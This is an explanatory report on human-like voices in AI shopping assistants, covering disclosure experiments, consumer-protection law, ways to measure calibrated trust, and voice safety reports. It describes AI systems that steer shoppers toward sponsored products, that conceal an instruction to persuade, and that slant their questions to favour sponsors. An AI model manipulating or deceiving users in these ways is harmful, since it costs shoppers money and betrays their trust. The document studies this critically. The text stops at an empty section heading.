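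Everyone knows Alexa is a machine and Amazon is a shop, so a seller can dispute the claim that people don't notice the influence. But Lee and Nass found that people can respond socially to a voice they know is synthetic, and in the experiment by Werner and colleagues, many people noticed the steering and it still worked on them. So even if the claim is false, people may not be much safer. The practice would then not be hidden influence, but it could still be manipulation under another definition.

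Sellers can also lose business by misleading people, because disappointed customers return their headphones, write bad reviews and stop listening to the assistant. This protects shoppers fairly well when they can tell that they made a bad purchase, but not when they are happy with the $97 headphones and never find out that the $79 pair would have suited them just as well.

How much a trusted voice helps or harms people also depends on the advice it delivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice persuades ten more shoppers to follow the assistant's advice, and that each gains $10 if the advice is good and loses $10 if it is bad. If eight of the ten get good advice, the voice leaves them better off overall:

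8 × $10 − 2 × $10 = $60

If only four do, the same voice costs them $20 in total. The argument therefore works only against sellers who give bad advice, not against a kind of voice in general.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion might not follow, because human sales staff do the same things. They smile and sound friendly, and many work on commission. Few people think that every friendly salesperson wrongs their customers. One explanation comes from Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, since shoppers broadly know the terms of their relationship with a salesperson.

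Consumers may be less sure about an assistant that also sets their alarms and plays music for their children than about a human salesperson. Werner and colleagues point out a difference in scale, since a chatbot can hold personalised sales conversations with millions of people at once. A company can make a synthetic voice sound equally enthusiastic about any product at no extra cost. Some human sales tactics are manipulative too, such as faking enthusiasm for whatever pays the highest commission, and they aren't a good model for an assistant.

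Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so a critic has to name the right. This is easy when the seller doesn't disclose a sponsor, because the seller is deceiving the shopper. A voice that sounds warmer for some products than others is close enough to deception for a similar complaint. But if the voice is pleasant and the advice is honest, it's hard to think of a right that the seller has infringed. The charge of manipulation therefore applies to particular uses of a human-like voice, not to the voice itself.

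### Who may be more exposed

There is little direct evidence about how children, older people or lonely people shop by voice, though people often assume these groups are the easiest to manipulate with a friendly voice.

In the LSE article, Schmitt suggests that reminders that a system isn't human could be particularly important for children and for patients receiving therapeutic support, but gives no data on either group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supposes that children and older people anthropomorphise social robots more because they understand less about how the robots work. Yet it also cites a study in which people in general projected feelings onto Sony's robot dog, Aibo.

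The study by Cohn and colleagues gives the assumption little support for older adults, since Baby Boomers were more sceptical than average about the accuracy of the answers. For lonely people, the case rests mainly on the theory that wanting company makes people anthropomorphise more, but someone could easily enjoy talking to Alexa every evening without ever buying anything from it.

The evidence about education is better, though it doesn't come from voice assistants. Owens and colleagues cite two large experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz, who found that people with less education were more susceptible to both mild and aggressive dark patterns.

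People with visual impairments have received too little research attention. Owens and colleagues cite work showing that these users find it particularly hard to discover which commands a voice assistant accepts, but didn't study how deceptive designs affect them. They stand to gain much from a good voice shopping assistant, but may also find it harder to check on a screen whether it left out a cheaper product.

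## Telling consumers that the speaker is a machine and the product is promoted

If a friendly sales voice misleads people because they don't know something, an obvious remedy is to tell them. Shoppers may not know that the speaker is a machine, which the assistant can disclose by saying "I'm an AI assistant". They also may not know who benefits when they follow its advice, which requires a statement more like "the company that makes these headphones paid for this suggestion". People often call both statements "disclosure", but an assistant can make one without the other, and they seem to have quite different effects.

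### How people respond when they recognise a sales pitch

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which describes how people cope with attempts to persuade them. Over the years, people learn what sellers want and which tactics they use. When they recognise a sales pitch, they use this knowledge to reinterpret what they hear. A shopper may at first take "you'll love them on the train" as a sincere opinion, but after learning that a sponsor paid for it, may discount the enthusiasm, think of objections or ask about another pair.

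In the model, people are more likely to resist a pitch once they recognise its motive, though they can still consider it fair and buy. Tannenbaum cites research by Campbell and Kirmani in which consumers scrutinised a recommendation more when its commercial motive came to mind easily. That may happen less often when the recommendation is spoken, because a listener trying to remember two prices has little attention left for motives.

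The model gives little reason to expect "I'm an AI assistant" to make people more resistant, because the statement doesn't mention a motive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure of the machine and disclosure of its motive in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK had a written conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The researchers presented it as outreach from a campaign and instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

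Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but the information wasn't new to them. In every group, 98 to 99% said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label thought they had seen one.

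Participants who read the instructions thought of more counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they weren't noticeably angrier. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. These results fit the Persuasion Knowledge Model well, but people answered these questions after giving their opinion of the policy, so the counterarguments may not have caused the smaller shift in opinion.

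Revealing the instructions had a much larger effect than the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment. One reason may be that participants here read that someone had told the chatbot to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so, which is stronger than "sponsored". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered. If the concealment mattered, an honest shop would see a smaller effect from disclosure, because it would have no instruction to conceal anything.

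A smaller effect isn't necessarily better. The chatbot presented evidence, and some people may have dismissed good evidence because it came from a chatbot. Similarly, a shopper who hears that a manufacturer paid for a suggestion might turn down the product that would have suited them best. Disclosure leads to calibrated trust only if people discount the advice by roughly the right amount.

### What people assume about a machine's motives

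Telling people that they are talking to a machine could make them less suspicious. *Something Smells Fishy*, by Hwang, Lee and Yoon, describes five experiments on sales situations where the attempt to persuade was obvious. People found messages from AI sales assistants more credible than messages from human ones because they thought an AI was less likely to have hidden motives. If shoppers think this way about Alexa, hearing "I'm an AI assistant" may reassure them when they should be considering whether someone earns a commission on the product.

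People seem to respond when someone points out that the company running an AI benefits from commissions, even though the AI itself does not. *Artificial Persuasion* (Tannenbaum, Farmer and Harding, 2026) found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce people's willingness to pay for products that an AI recommends, relative to products that a human recommends. Willingness to pay is the highest price someone would accept for a product, so it shows more than whether they like it. The paper also cites work by Yang, Gu and Chen on a commercial penalty for AI sellers that seem to pursue only profit.

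These findings fit together if people already expect a salesperson to want the sale but don't expect it of a machine. Disclosing the motive then tells them something new only when the speaker is a machine. *Sponsorship Disclosure in Native Advertising* (2023) describes a similar result on social media. A sponsorship label made people more aware of persuasion when a celebrity had written the post but not when the company had, presumably because people expect companies to advertise. Shoppers may likewise know that Amazon wants to sell them headphones but not suspect that a manufacturer has paid for its product to come first.

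### The loan calls

The best-known experiment on disclosing a machine's identity, Luo, Tong and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), used real sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, whom a computer had randomly assigned to a human worker or a voice chatbot. According to Leeuwis's *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, the calls offered borrowers with good repayment records a loan renewal, with a promotion that ended after 24 hours. The chatbot spoke in a female voice, and 97% of customers didn't notice that it was a machine. Some customers were told at the start of the conversation, some at the end, some only after they had made their decision, and some not at all.

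Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. If an inexperienced worker sold 10 loans, the undisclosed chatbot would therefore sell about 40 in the same number of calls, and the disclosed one only about 8:

40 × (1 − 0.797) ≈ 8

Leeuwis reports that over 56% of customers hung up after the early disclosure. If nobody hung up on the undisclosed chatbot, these hang-ups alone would have cut sales to about 44% of the undisclosed chatbot's level. Sales fell to about 20% of that level, so customers who stayed on the line after the disclosure bought less than half as often as those who spoke to the undisclosed chatbot (0.203 / 0.44 ≈ 0.46). If some customers also hung up on the undisclosed chatbot, the drop among those who stayed was larger.

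Luo and colleagues see this as a prejudice against machines. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same chatbot and performed just as well. The argument is reasonable for knowledge but weaker for empathy, because someone who learns that a sympathetic caller is software has a good reason to reconsider how empathetic it is.

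The chatbot's results also showed only that it was good at selling loans, not that it was good at telling people whether they need one, which is what a borrower would want to know. Someone who dislikes unexpected sales calls from machines isn't making a mistake by hanging up. Researchers would have to follow customers for longer to find out whether the disclosure helped or hurt them. Prejudice cost customers money if they hung up and later took out more expensive loans elsewhere. But the disclosure would have protected people who renewed without knowing the caller was a machine if they later regretted it.

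Luo and colleagues suggest protecting sales by waiting to tell customers that the speaker is a machine. This works for the company, but customers who find out after they have decided can't use the information unless they are free to cancel.

### Whether later experiments repeat the result

No later experiment in this section found a fall near 80%. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to different versions of a call from a voice chatbot. The response rate fell by about 11% when the chatbot began by saying what it was. These drivers were hearing about paid work from a platform they already used, so they had more reason to keep listening than someone called about a loan.

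In other versions, Xu and colleagues made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. The probability of a response rose by 5.6%, calls became 24.9% longer, and drivers were 10.1% more likely to say they intended to accept an order. Accepting a haulage job differs from buying headphones, and a driver who intends to accept an order may not complete it. Still, the experiment was large, randomised and run outside the laboratory, and more human-like speech changed what people did. This makes it better evidence for such an effect than the small experiments on meals and Mandarin voices.

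The filler words also improved the results when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, found a similar pattern with text chatbots. Disclosure reduced trust in the company, and lower trust was associated with weaker purchase intentions, but this harm disappeared when the chatbot had enough social cues to create a strong sense of social presence. A company can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and use a few hesitations to regain the lost trust. This is a problem if the social cues undo sensible caution, but not if they only correct for a prejudice that the disclosure triggered.

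De Cicco and colleagues provide some evidence of prejudice. When the chatbot revealed its identity during the conversation, trust fell mainly among people who scored high on "speciesism", here meaning the belief that humans are superior to non-human entities. Trust didn't fall when the disclosure came before the conversation. Trust in the company also fell among people who had known from the start that they were dealing with a chatbot, so a reminder alone can reduce trust. This is hard to reconcile with the British experiment, where the AI label had no measurable effect on people who already knew.

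Disclosure alone also had no detectable effect in the investment game with cloned voices, although players trusted the AI most when it used their own voice and disclosed that it was an AI. Schanke and colleagues suggest that players of the other versions may already have suspected that they were dealing with a machine, and may have seen the lack of disclosure as an attempt to deceive them.

Much of the disagreement, though not all of it, comes from differences in what people knew beforehand. The loan customers had mistaken a machine for a person and then learned the truth, whereas people who talk to Alexa already know it is a machine. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Alexa announced that it was an AI. It is more relevant to unsolicited calls from human-sounding agents. Even there, the effect may have shrunk since 2019, because Luo and colleagues found it weaker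 among customers with experience of AI.

### Labels that people hear

Telling listeners about a payment means deciding how to word the label, when to say it and how often. Research on sponsored reviews and television offers some evidence on these choices. Pfeuffer (2018), in *The Effects and Underlying Mechanisms of Sponsorship Disclosure in eWOM*, showed 462 American adults a product review video a little over a minute long. Depending on the version, the video disclosed its sponsorship in writing, in speech, in both or not at all. Participants couldn't pause or replay it.

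Afterwards, hardly anyone mentioned the sponsorship unprompted, only 13 of the 347 people whose video had disclosed it. Many more remembered it when asked directly:

| Disclosure | Correctly remembered it when asked | Share who really noticed, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 39% | 23% |
| Spoken | 65% | 56% |
| Both | 70% | 63% |

The last column is a rough correction. Among people whose video had no disclosure, 20% got the question wrong, presumably because they thought they remembered one. If people who missed a real disclosure guessed "yes" equally often, the share n who noticed the spoken one satisfies

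n + 0.20 × (1 − n) = 0.65

so n is about 0.56. Pfeuffer describes recall as three times as probable with the spoken disclosure as with the written one, but three is the ratio of the odds. The percentage itself was about 1.7 times as high.

So a spoken label can be easier to notice than a written one, at least in a video where the viewer is looking at the product. But noticing the label didn't change how strongly people thought the video was trying to sell or persuade. They may have assumed this intent from the start, or heard "sponsored" without considering what it implied.

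A spoken label also has the disadvantage that shoppers have to remember it. On a web page, the word "Sponsored" is still next to the headphones when the shopper clicks "buy." If a voice assistant describes three pairs and only the first is sponsored, the listener has to remember which one it was, as well as the prices. This experiment couldn't show that disadvantage because it used a short video with one product.

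The best time to label a promotion depends on the label's purpose. On television, labels shown before or during sponsored content have made viewers think about it more critically, while labels shown at the end have not. This favours having the assistant say "this is an ad" before the pitch. But the shopper may have forgotten the label by the time the assistant asks, "Shall I order it?", which is a reason to repeat it then.

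The length of the disclosure may matter too. *Sponsorship Disclosure in Native Advertising* describes a television study in which a label shown for six seconds made viewers aware of the persuasion, while one shown for three seconds did not. Six seconds of speech at 150 words a minute is 15 words, about enough for "The company that makes these headphones paid us to suggest them to you first." The word "sponsored" takes less than a second. The television figures can't set a minimum for speech, because viewers had to spot the label before they could read it, but they suggest that a quick mention is easy to miss.

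A long label before every suggestion would soon become tiresome, and people might stop listening to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their own disclosure could weaken with repetition. An experiment with a single conversation can't measure this, but someone who shops by voice every week would hear the same label dozens of times a year.

Companies also have a reason to choose gentle wording. In a second experiment, Pfeuffer compared a general statement of sponsorship with statements that the reviewer had received a free product, a payment or a sales commission. Disclosing a payment or commission lowered trust and made people view the brand less favourably, but disclosing a free product did not. A shop that can choose its wording might therefore prefer "from one of our partners" to "we earn a commission on these", even if both are true.

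### One sponsored recommendation under several laws

Suppose a shopper asks a smart speaker for headphones, and the assistant replies in a warm, natural voice: "I'd go for these. They're $97, and you'll love them on the train. Shall I order them?" The manufacturer has paid for its headphones to be recommended first, but the assistant doesn't mention it. Different laws cover different parts of this reply.

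| Rule | What is speaking | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must make sure people know it's an AI, unless that is obvious | No duty |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No specific duty | Traders must clearly disclose payment for a higher place in search results |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | No specific duty, but deception is unlawful | Advertising must be distinguishable from other results |
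| California's bot law | Sellers may not use a bot to mislead buyers about what it is | No duty |
| China's labelling and advertising rules | Providers must label synthetic speech | Consumers must be able to recognise advertising |

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. It requires providers to tell people, no later than their first interaction with the system, that it is a machine. If an owner set up the speaker and calls it by name, the provider can argue that this is already obvious. It is less obvious to a customer who answers the phone to a fluent sales agent, so the rule helps people like the loan customers most. It does not require disclosure of the manufacturer's payment.

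Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, also bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Not disclosing the payment might count as deceptive, but spending $18 too much on headphones is unlikely to count as significant harm. The same technique in a call about an expensive loan could come much closer to meeting the harm threshold.

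European consumer law covers the headphones example better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, and since 2022 the list has included providing search results without clearly disclosing advertising or payment for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them, so a spoken answer shouldn't be exempt merely because it doesn't appear on a page. A company could still argue that a single suggestion in a conversation isn't a search result. Regulators could then rely on the directive's general rule against hiding commercial intent. Neither provision specifies how long or how loud a spoken label must be.

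In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on deceptive practices. In June 2013, the FTC's staff (2013) wrote to search companies about distinguishing advertising from other results, and the FTC announced that the guidance applied whatever form search might take in future. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After "Decline In Compliance"* quotes the letter's advice that, if a voice interface delivers the results, the disclosure should be audible, at a volume and cadence that ordinary listeners can follow. The letter is only staff guidance, though, so the FTC would still have to show that a missing label was deceptive under the FTC Act.

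Companies can dispute whether a recommendation is paid, as Google did in an older case. iTnews' *When it comes to disclosing sponsors, your Google Assistant may be mute* describes how Google's assistant recommended plumbers, without a disclaimer, from a database made up mainly of members of a Google marketing programme. Google said the results weren't ads because nobody paid for them to appear through the assistant. But businesses had to join the programme to buy ads on Google's website, and many had joined for that reason. Five advertising lawyers told Reuters that the feature came close to breaking the disclosure rules.

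California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase. A company that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. Schanke and colleagues describe the law more broadly, as a duty to disclose at the start of any customer interaction, with fines of up to $2,500 each. Under the statute itself, Alexa would probably not need to disclose anything to users who already know what it is. The statute also defines a bot as an automated online account, which is an awkward description of a home voice assistant.

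China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, let providers mark AI-generated audio with a spoken notice, a rhythmic signal or a notice on the interface. The related national standard uses a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code, which is quick but doesn't inform shoppers who don't recognise it. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require a clear notice that the user is dealing with an AI and would forbid emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions. An assistant that sounds hurt when a shopper says no seems closer to what the regulator had in mind than one that only looks up prices.

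All these payment rules are easiest to apply when a manufacturer has paid for placement. If the shop earns more on the $97 pair and has its assistant describe that pair more warmly, there is no sponsor to name. The shop can also say that its commercial intent is obvious, because customers know that shops want to sell things. A regulator would have to argue that the tone itself was misleading or put undue pressure on the customer, which is much harder to prove than a missing label.

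## Designing and testing a voice for a shopping assistant

A company can follow every disclosure rule and still not know whether its assistant's voice helps or misleads shoppers. It can't find out from sales figures or trust ratings, because either can rise when shoppers accept more bad advice. A useful test has to measure separately how often shoppers accept good recommendations and how often they accept bad ones.

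### Measuring calibrated trust

If people's trust matches the quality of the advice, they should accept good recommendations much more often than bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A simple measure that responds to both is the acceptance gap:

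acceptance gap = % of good recommendations accepted − % of bad recommendations accepted

A perfect judge of advice would have a gap of 100 points. Someone who accepts all advice or none of it would have a gap of zero.

Here is an invented example in which a company makes its assistant's voice warmer:

| | Plain voice | Warmer voice |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 80% | 85% |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 30% | 45% |
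| Acceptance gap | 50 points | 40 points |

Shoppers rely on the assistant more, and the company sells more headphones. But the shoppers have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

Whether shoppers are worse off overall with the warmer voice also depends on how much of the advice is good. If q is the share of recommendations that are good, the warmer voice leads to 5q more good purchases and 15(1 − q) more bad ones per hundred recommendations. These are equal when q is 0.75. If 90% of the advice is good, shoppers make 3 more right decisions per hundred with the warmer voice, and if only half is good, they make 5 fewer. This treats missing a good pair as just as bad as buying a bad one. A company should therefore publish its acceptance rates for good and bad advice and the share of its advice that is good, not just the gap between the two rates.

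*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a real example from outside shopping, using an AI that gave correct advice 75% of the time. Between two of its interfaces, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of incorrect advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. The share of right decisions still rose from about 62% to 67%, because people followed the AI more and it was usually right. Anyone who looked only at that share might have concluded that the second interface had improved people's judgement.

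A test of the assistant also needs a definition of accepting advice, since a shopper who was already going to buy the recommended product hasn't relied on the assistant. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a person's own first decision differed from the AI's. Where people made no first decision, it estimates acceptance by comparing them with a group that received no advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, as abandoning a correct decision because of wrong advice.

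A comparison group seems better for shopping, because asking people to pick a pair before they hear the assistant could itself change how they respond. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite older research in which people favoured supporting evidence more strongly once they had committed to a belief.

The hardest part is deciding which recommendations are good, because people want different things from headphones. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, several rankings were defensible, so moving towards the AI's ranking wasn't a mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling participants what they need, or by having the assistant recommend a product that is plainly worse value than another. Neither method works well for comfort or sound quality, so researchers would have to ask buyers about those again a few weeks later, or count returns.

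### An experiment that separates the causes

The experiment needs three versions of the assistant, using text, a plain voice and a human-like voice, to separate the effect of speech from that of human-likeness. It should test each version with both good and bad advice, making six conditions, to measure the acceptance gap as well.

Each participant could receive a budget of $120 and a short description of what they need, such as 20 hours of battery life and a microphone for calls. The assistant would describe several pairs of headphones and recommend one. The good recommendation would be a $79 pair that meets every need, and the bad one would be a $97 pair that is no better in any way. Participants could buy any pair or nothing.

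To put real money at stake, the researchers could pick one participant in ten at random and give them the headphones they chose and any money they hadn't spent. Another group would see the products without a recommendation, to show how many people would buy each pair anyway. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the bad advice and refund anyone who lost money because of it.

The diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues is a good model for the recordings because it used matched wording and loudness. But it can't be used to calculate an acceptance gap, because the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct.

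A shopping experiment should also match the voices for clarity, which theirs did not do. Researchers can first play the recordings to other people, ask them to write down what they hear, and adjust a voice if people miss more of its words. The voices should also speak at the same number of words per minute, unlike those in the meal experiment. Researchers can't match everything, since varied pitch is part of what makes a voice sound human. They should use several voices of each kind so that the result doesn't depend on one particularly charming speaker.

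If the gap between how often people accept good and bad advice is equally narrow with both voices and wider with text, the likely cause is listening, and changing the voice won't help much. If the gap narrows only with the human-like voice, critics of human-like design have a strong case. The human-like voice might also raise acceptance of good and bad advice equally, making it more persuasive without making people worse at telling good advice from bad. It would then do harm only if enough of the advice were bad. The gap could also widen with the human-like voice, perhaps because people enjoy the voice and pay more attention, which would be a good reason to use it.

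It's still useful to ask people how much they trust the assistant. If trust rises while the gap narrows, a company that uses only questionnaires will draw the wrong conclusion. Few of the studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed collected both kinds of data.

### How many people it needs

Suppose that 30% of people accept a bad recommendation in the plain voice, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 40% with the human-like voice. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power), and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people they need for each voice is roughly

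n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so about 355 people per group is a sensible target.

Detecting a change in the acceptance gap takes more people, because the gap combines two uncertain percentages for each voice. For the invented example, where it falls from 50 to 40 points, the calculation has to include all four acceptance rates:

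n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275 + 0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.10² ≈ 584

The test would need 584 people in each of four conditions, or roughly 3,500 for all six, plus the group without a recommendation. If one participant in ten received headphones and the leftover cash from a $120 budget, these rewards would cost about $42,000.

Giving each person several recommendations would reduce the number of participants needed. But people who notice one bad recommendation may distrust the next, and the experiment would then partly measure how quickly they learn. A retailer could avoid much of the cost by testing voices on real customers, but it would need a very good justification for deliberately giving them bad advice. It could instead have experts grade the recommendations its assistant already makes.

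### Design choices and the evidence for them

Researchers and companies have suggested many ways to make a shopping voice less misleading. Few of these remedies have direct evidence behind them.

| Design choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Use one voice for all options | Proposed; an experiment suggests there is a problem but didn't test the remedy |
| State the price difference and repeat it | Partly tested: stating a comparison helped listeners, but not with prices |
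| Show the options on a screen | Partly tested: experiments replaced the voice with a screen instead of adding one |
| Offer an unsponsored alternative | Proposed |
| Let users choose the voice | Proposed |
| Limit claims of feeling or friendship | In use for teenagers; effect on shopping untested |
| Use a plainly artificial voice | Tested with medical advice, with no detectable effect on choices |

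**One voice for all options.** Dubiel and colleagues recommend guidelines under which assistants would present options with "equitable vocal attributes". This would prevent the kind of contrast between voices used in their meal experiment. But a single voice can still sound more enthusiastic about one product than another. Dubiel and colleagues also suspect that slightly degrading a voice could influence choices even with only one assistant. A good rule would therefore cover pace, loudness and tone as well as the choice of speaker. It should also extend beyond products, since a company could transfer customers to an agent with a less attractive voice when they want to cancel a subscription.

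**Stating the price difference.** Shoppers tend to neglect prices they hear, so the assistant could do the subtraction for them: "These are $97, which is $18 more than the first pair." Stating a comparison helped Munz's listeners with other product facts and should help with prices too. The assistant could also repeat the difference just before asking "Shall I order them?", which would take only a few seconds and remind shoppers of it as they decide. Neither use has been tested. Sellers may be less enthusiastic, because stating the difference could lose them some upgrades.

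Park and colleagues compared a voice with a screen, but didn't test a device that talks and shows prices at the same time. A screen also makes it easier to ask for a full comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. A short request for a comparison table removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The study measured what the models recommended, not what people bought. Still, shoppers can use this remedy without waiting for a company or regulator to act, provided they can read the table instead of having to listen to it.

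After a sponsored recommendation, the assistant could add, "The best pair without a sponsor is $79," so that the shopper has something to compare it with. But sponsorship can also affect the questions the assistant asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the features on which a sponsor's product does well. If the assistant asks about noise cancelling and never about weight, a shopper may truthfully say they want noise cancelling and end up with a heavy pair they dislike. The software that picks the product can be unbiased and still choose badly, because its only information is what the shopper said.

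That study used synthetic shoppers, so it can't show how much real people would lose, but it does show a weakness in the remedy, since the "unsponsored" pair would depend on the same slanted questions. An assistant should therefore ask the questions that matter most to the shopper and describe the alternative with as much detail and interest as the sponsored product.

**A choice of voices.** Dubiel and colleagues suggest adjustable voices as a way to reduce unintended influence. Pias and colleagues also want people to be able to choose among more tones, ages and genders. According to their 2024 paper, Alexa had one male and one female voice for each of a few accents, and Google Assistant had twelve voices. Pias and colleagues expect the choice to make people more comfortable and engaged, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better judges of advice. Someone could easily choose the voice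 they find hardest to refuse. Letting customers choose would at least stop a company from assigning each of them whichever voice sells the most.

To test this remedy, researchers should randomly decide which shoppers get to choose a voice. Comparing shoppers who picked a warm voice with those who picked a plain one would be misleading, because the two groups may already have shopped differently.

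**Limits on claims of feeling.** Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that the teenage version of ChatGPT may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan argues that this proves OpenAI could protect adults in the same way but chooses not to. The restriction shows that such protection is technically possible, but not that adults would benefit equally. A similar rule for shopping assistants may have little effect on sales, since conversational style had no reliable effect on choices in the stock-ranking experiment. The better reason to ban statements like "I love these headphones" is that they imply the assistant has used the product when it has not.

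Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a proposal to make medical AI sound and behave unlike a person, so that patients don't confuse it with a doctor. In their own experiment, the choice of voice made no detectable difference to people's diagnoses, so they conclude that designers should concentrate on what the system tells people. They suggest expressing uncertainty, mentioning alternatives and asking people why their first guess might be wrong, though they didn't test these remedies. A shopping assistant could say, "These are tight, so they may be uncomfortable with glasses." An artificial-sounding voice is a disadvantage if it is harder to follow, especially for blind shoppers.

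### What developers' guidelines cover

The companies that build the underlying models also publish rules for how those models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 follows five values, including honesty and human agency.

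The most relevant rule for shopping is OpenAI's promise never to use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This is one of the Model Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found unchanged in the October version.

The promise would rule out secretly telling ChatGPT to favour a brand of headphones. It doesn't cover a retailer that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model and writes the assistant's instructions. It's unclear how the promise applies to Sponsored Agents, which talk to people inside ChatGPT for a business.

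In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that when users might regret a choice, the model should consider how they might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and help them reflect without deciding for them. OpenAI's example is an angry email. In shopping, the same principle would favour mentioning the $18 before placing the order, then placing it if the shopper still wants the more expensive pair.

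Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case for a shopping assistant would be a truthful, enthusiastic description of a product with a high profit margin. Mowshowitz also regrets that the update removed guidance such as "love humanity", and contrasts OpenAI's rules for action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. A model's warm character makes the retailer's instructions matter more, though it isn't necessarily a risk to shoppers.

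### What voice safety reports measure

OpenAI's 2024 safety report for GPT-4o warned that a human-like voice could affect trust and make the model's false statements more of a problem, Quartz reported. Testers had also spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, with one telling it, "This is our last day together."

Later safety reports put numbers on one part of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models that can listen and talk at the same time, which lets them handle pauses and interruptions more like a person. Its emotional-reliance test checks for replies that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced a similar test for text, the score is the share of replies that another language model judges acceptable. These are the scores for the voice models, where higher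 is better:

| Test prompts | Older model | GPT-Live-1 | Older small model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from real users' recordings | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Written for the test and turned into speech | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The new models did much better on the synthetic prompts but no better on the real ones. OpenAI says the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 wasn't statistically significant. The lack of improvement is still a little disappointing, because OpenAI built the test from situations the older models handled imperfectly, which ought to favour the newer ones. OpenAI suggests real conversations are more ambiguous and have longer histories, which is a good reason to test shopping assistants on real requests as well as invented ones.

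OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the scores don't mean that 18% of conversations with GPT-Live-1 encourage dependence. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the tone of a spoken reply affects its score, so a sigh might make no difference.

Measuring emotional reliance is also a poor substitute for testing whether an assistant steers people towards particular products. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* describes an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which found that emotional bonds developed mainly among a small group of heavy voice users. A shopper can follow bad advice about headphones without such a bond. OpenAI had testers look for scams and manipulation in the GPT-Live models but published no scores for these, and none of the published scores measures product steering.

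### What benchmarks measure

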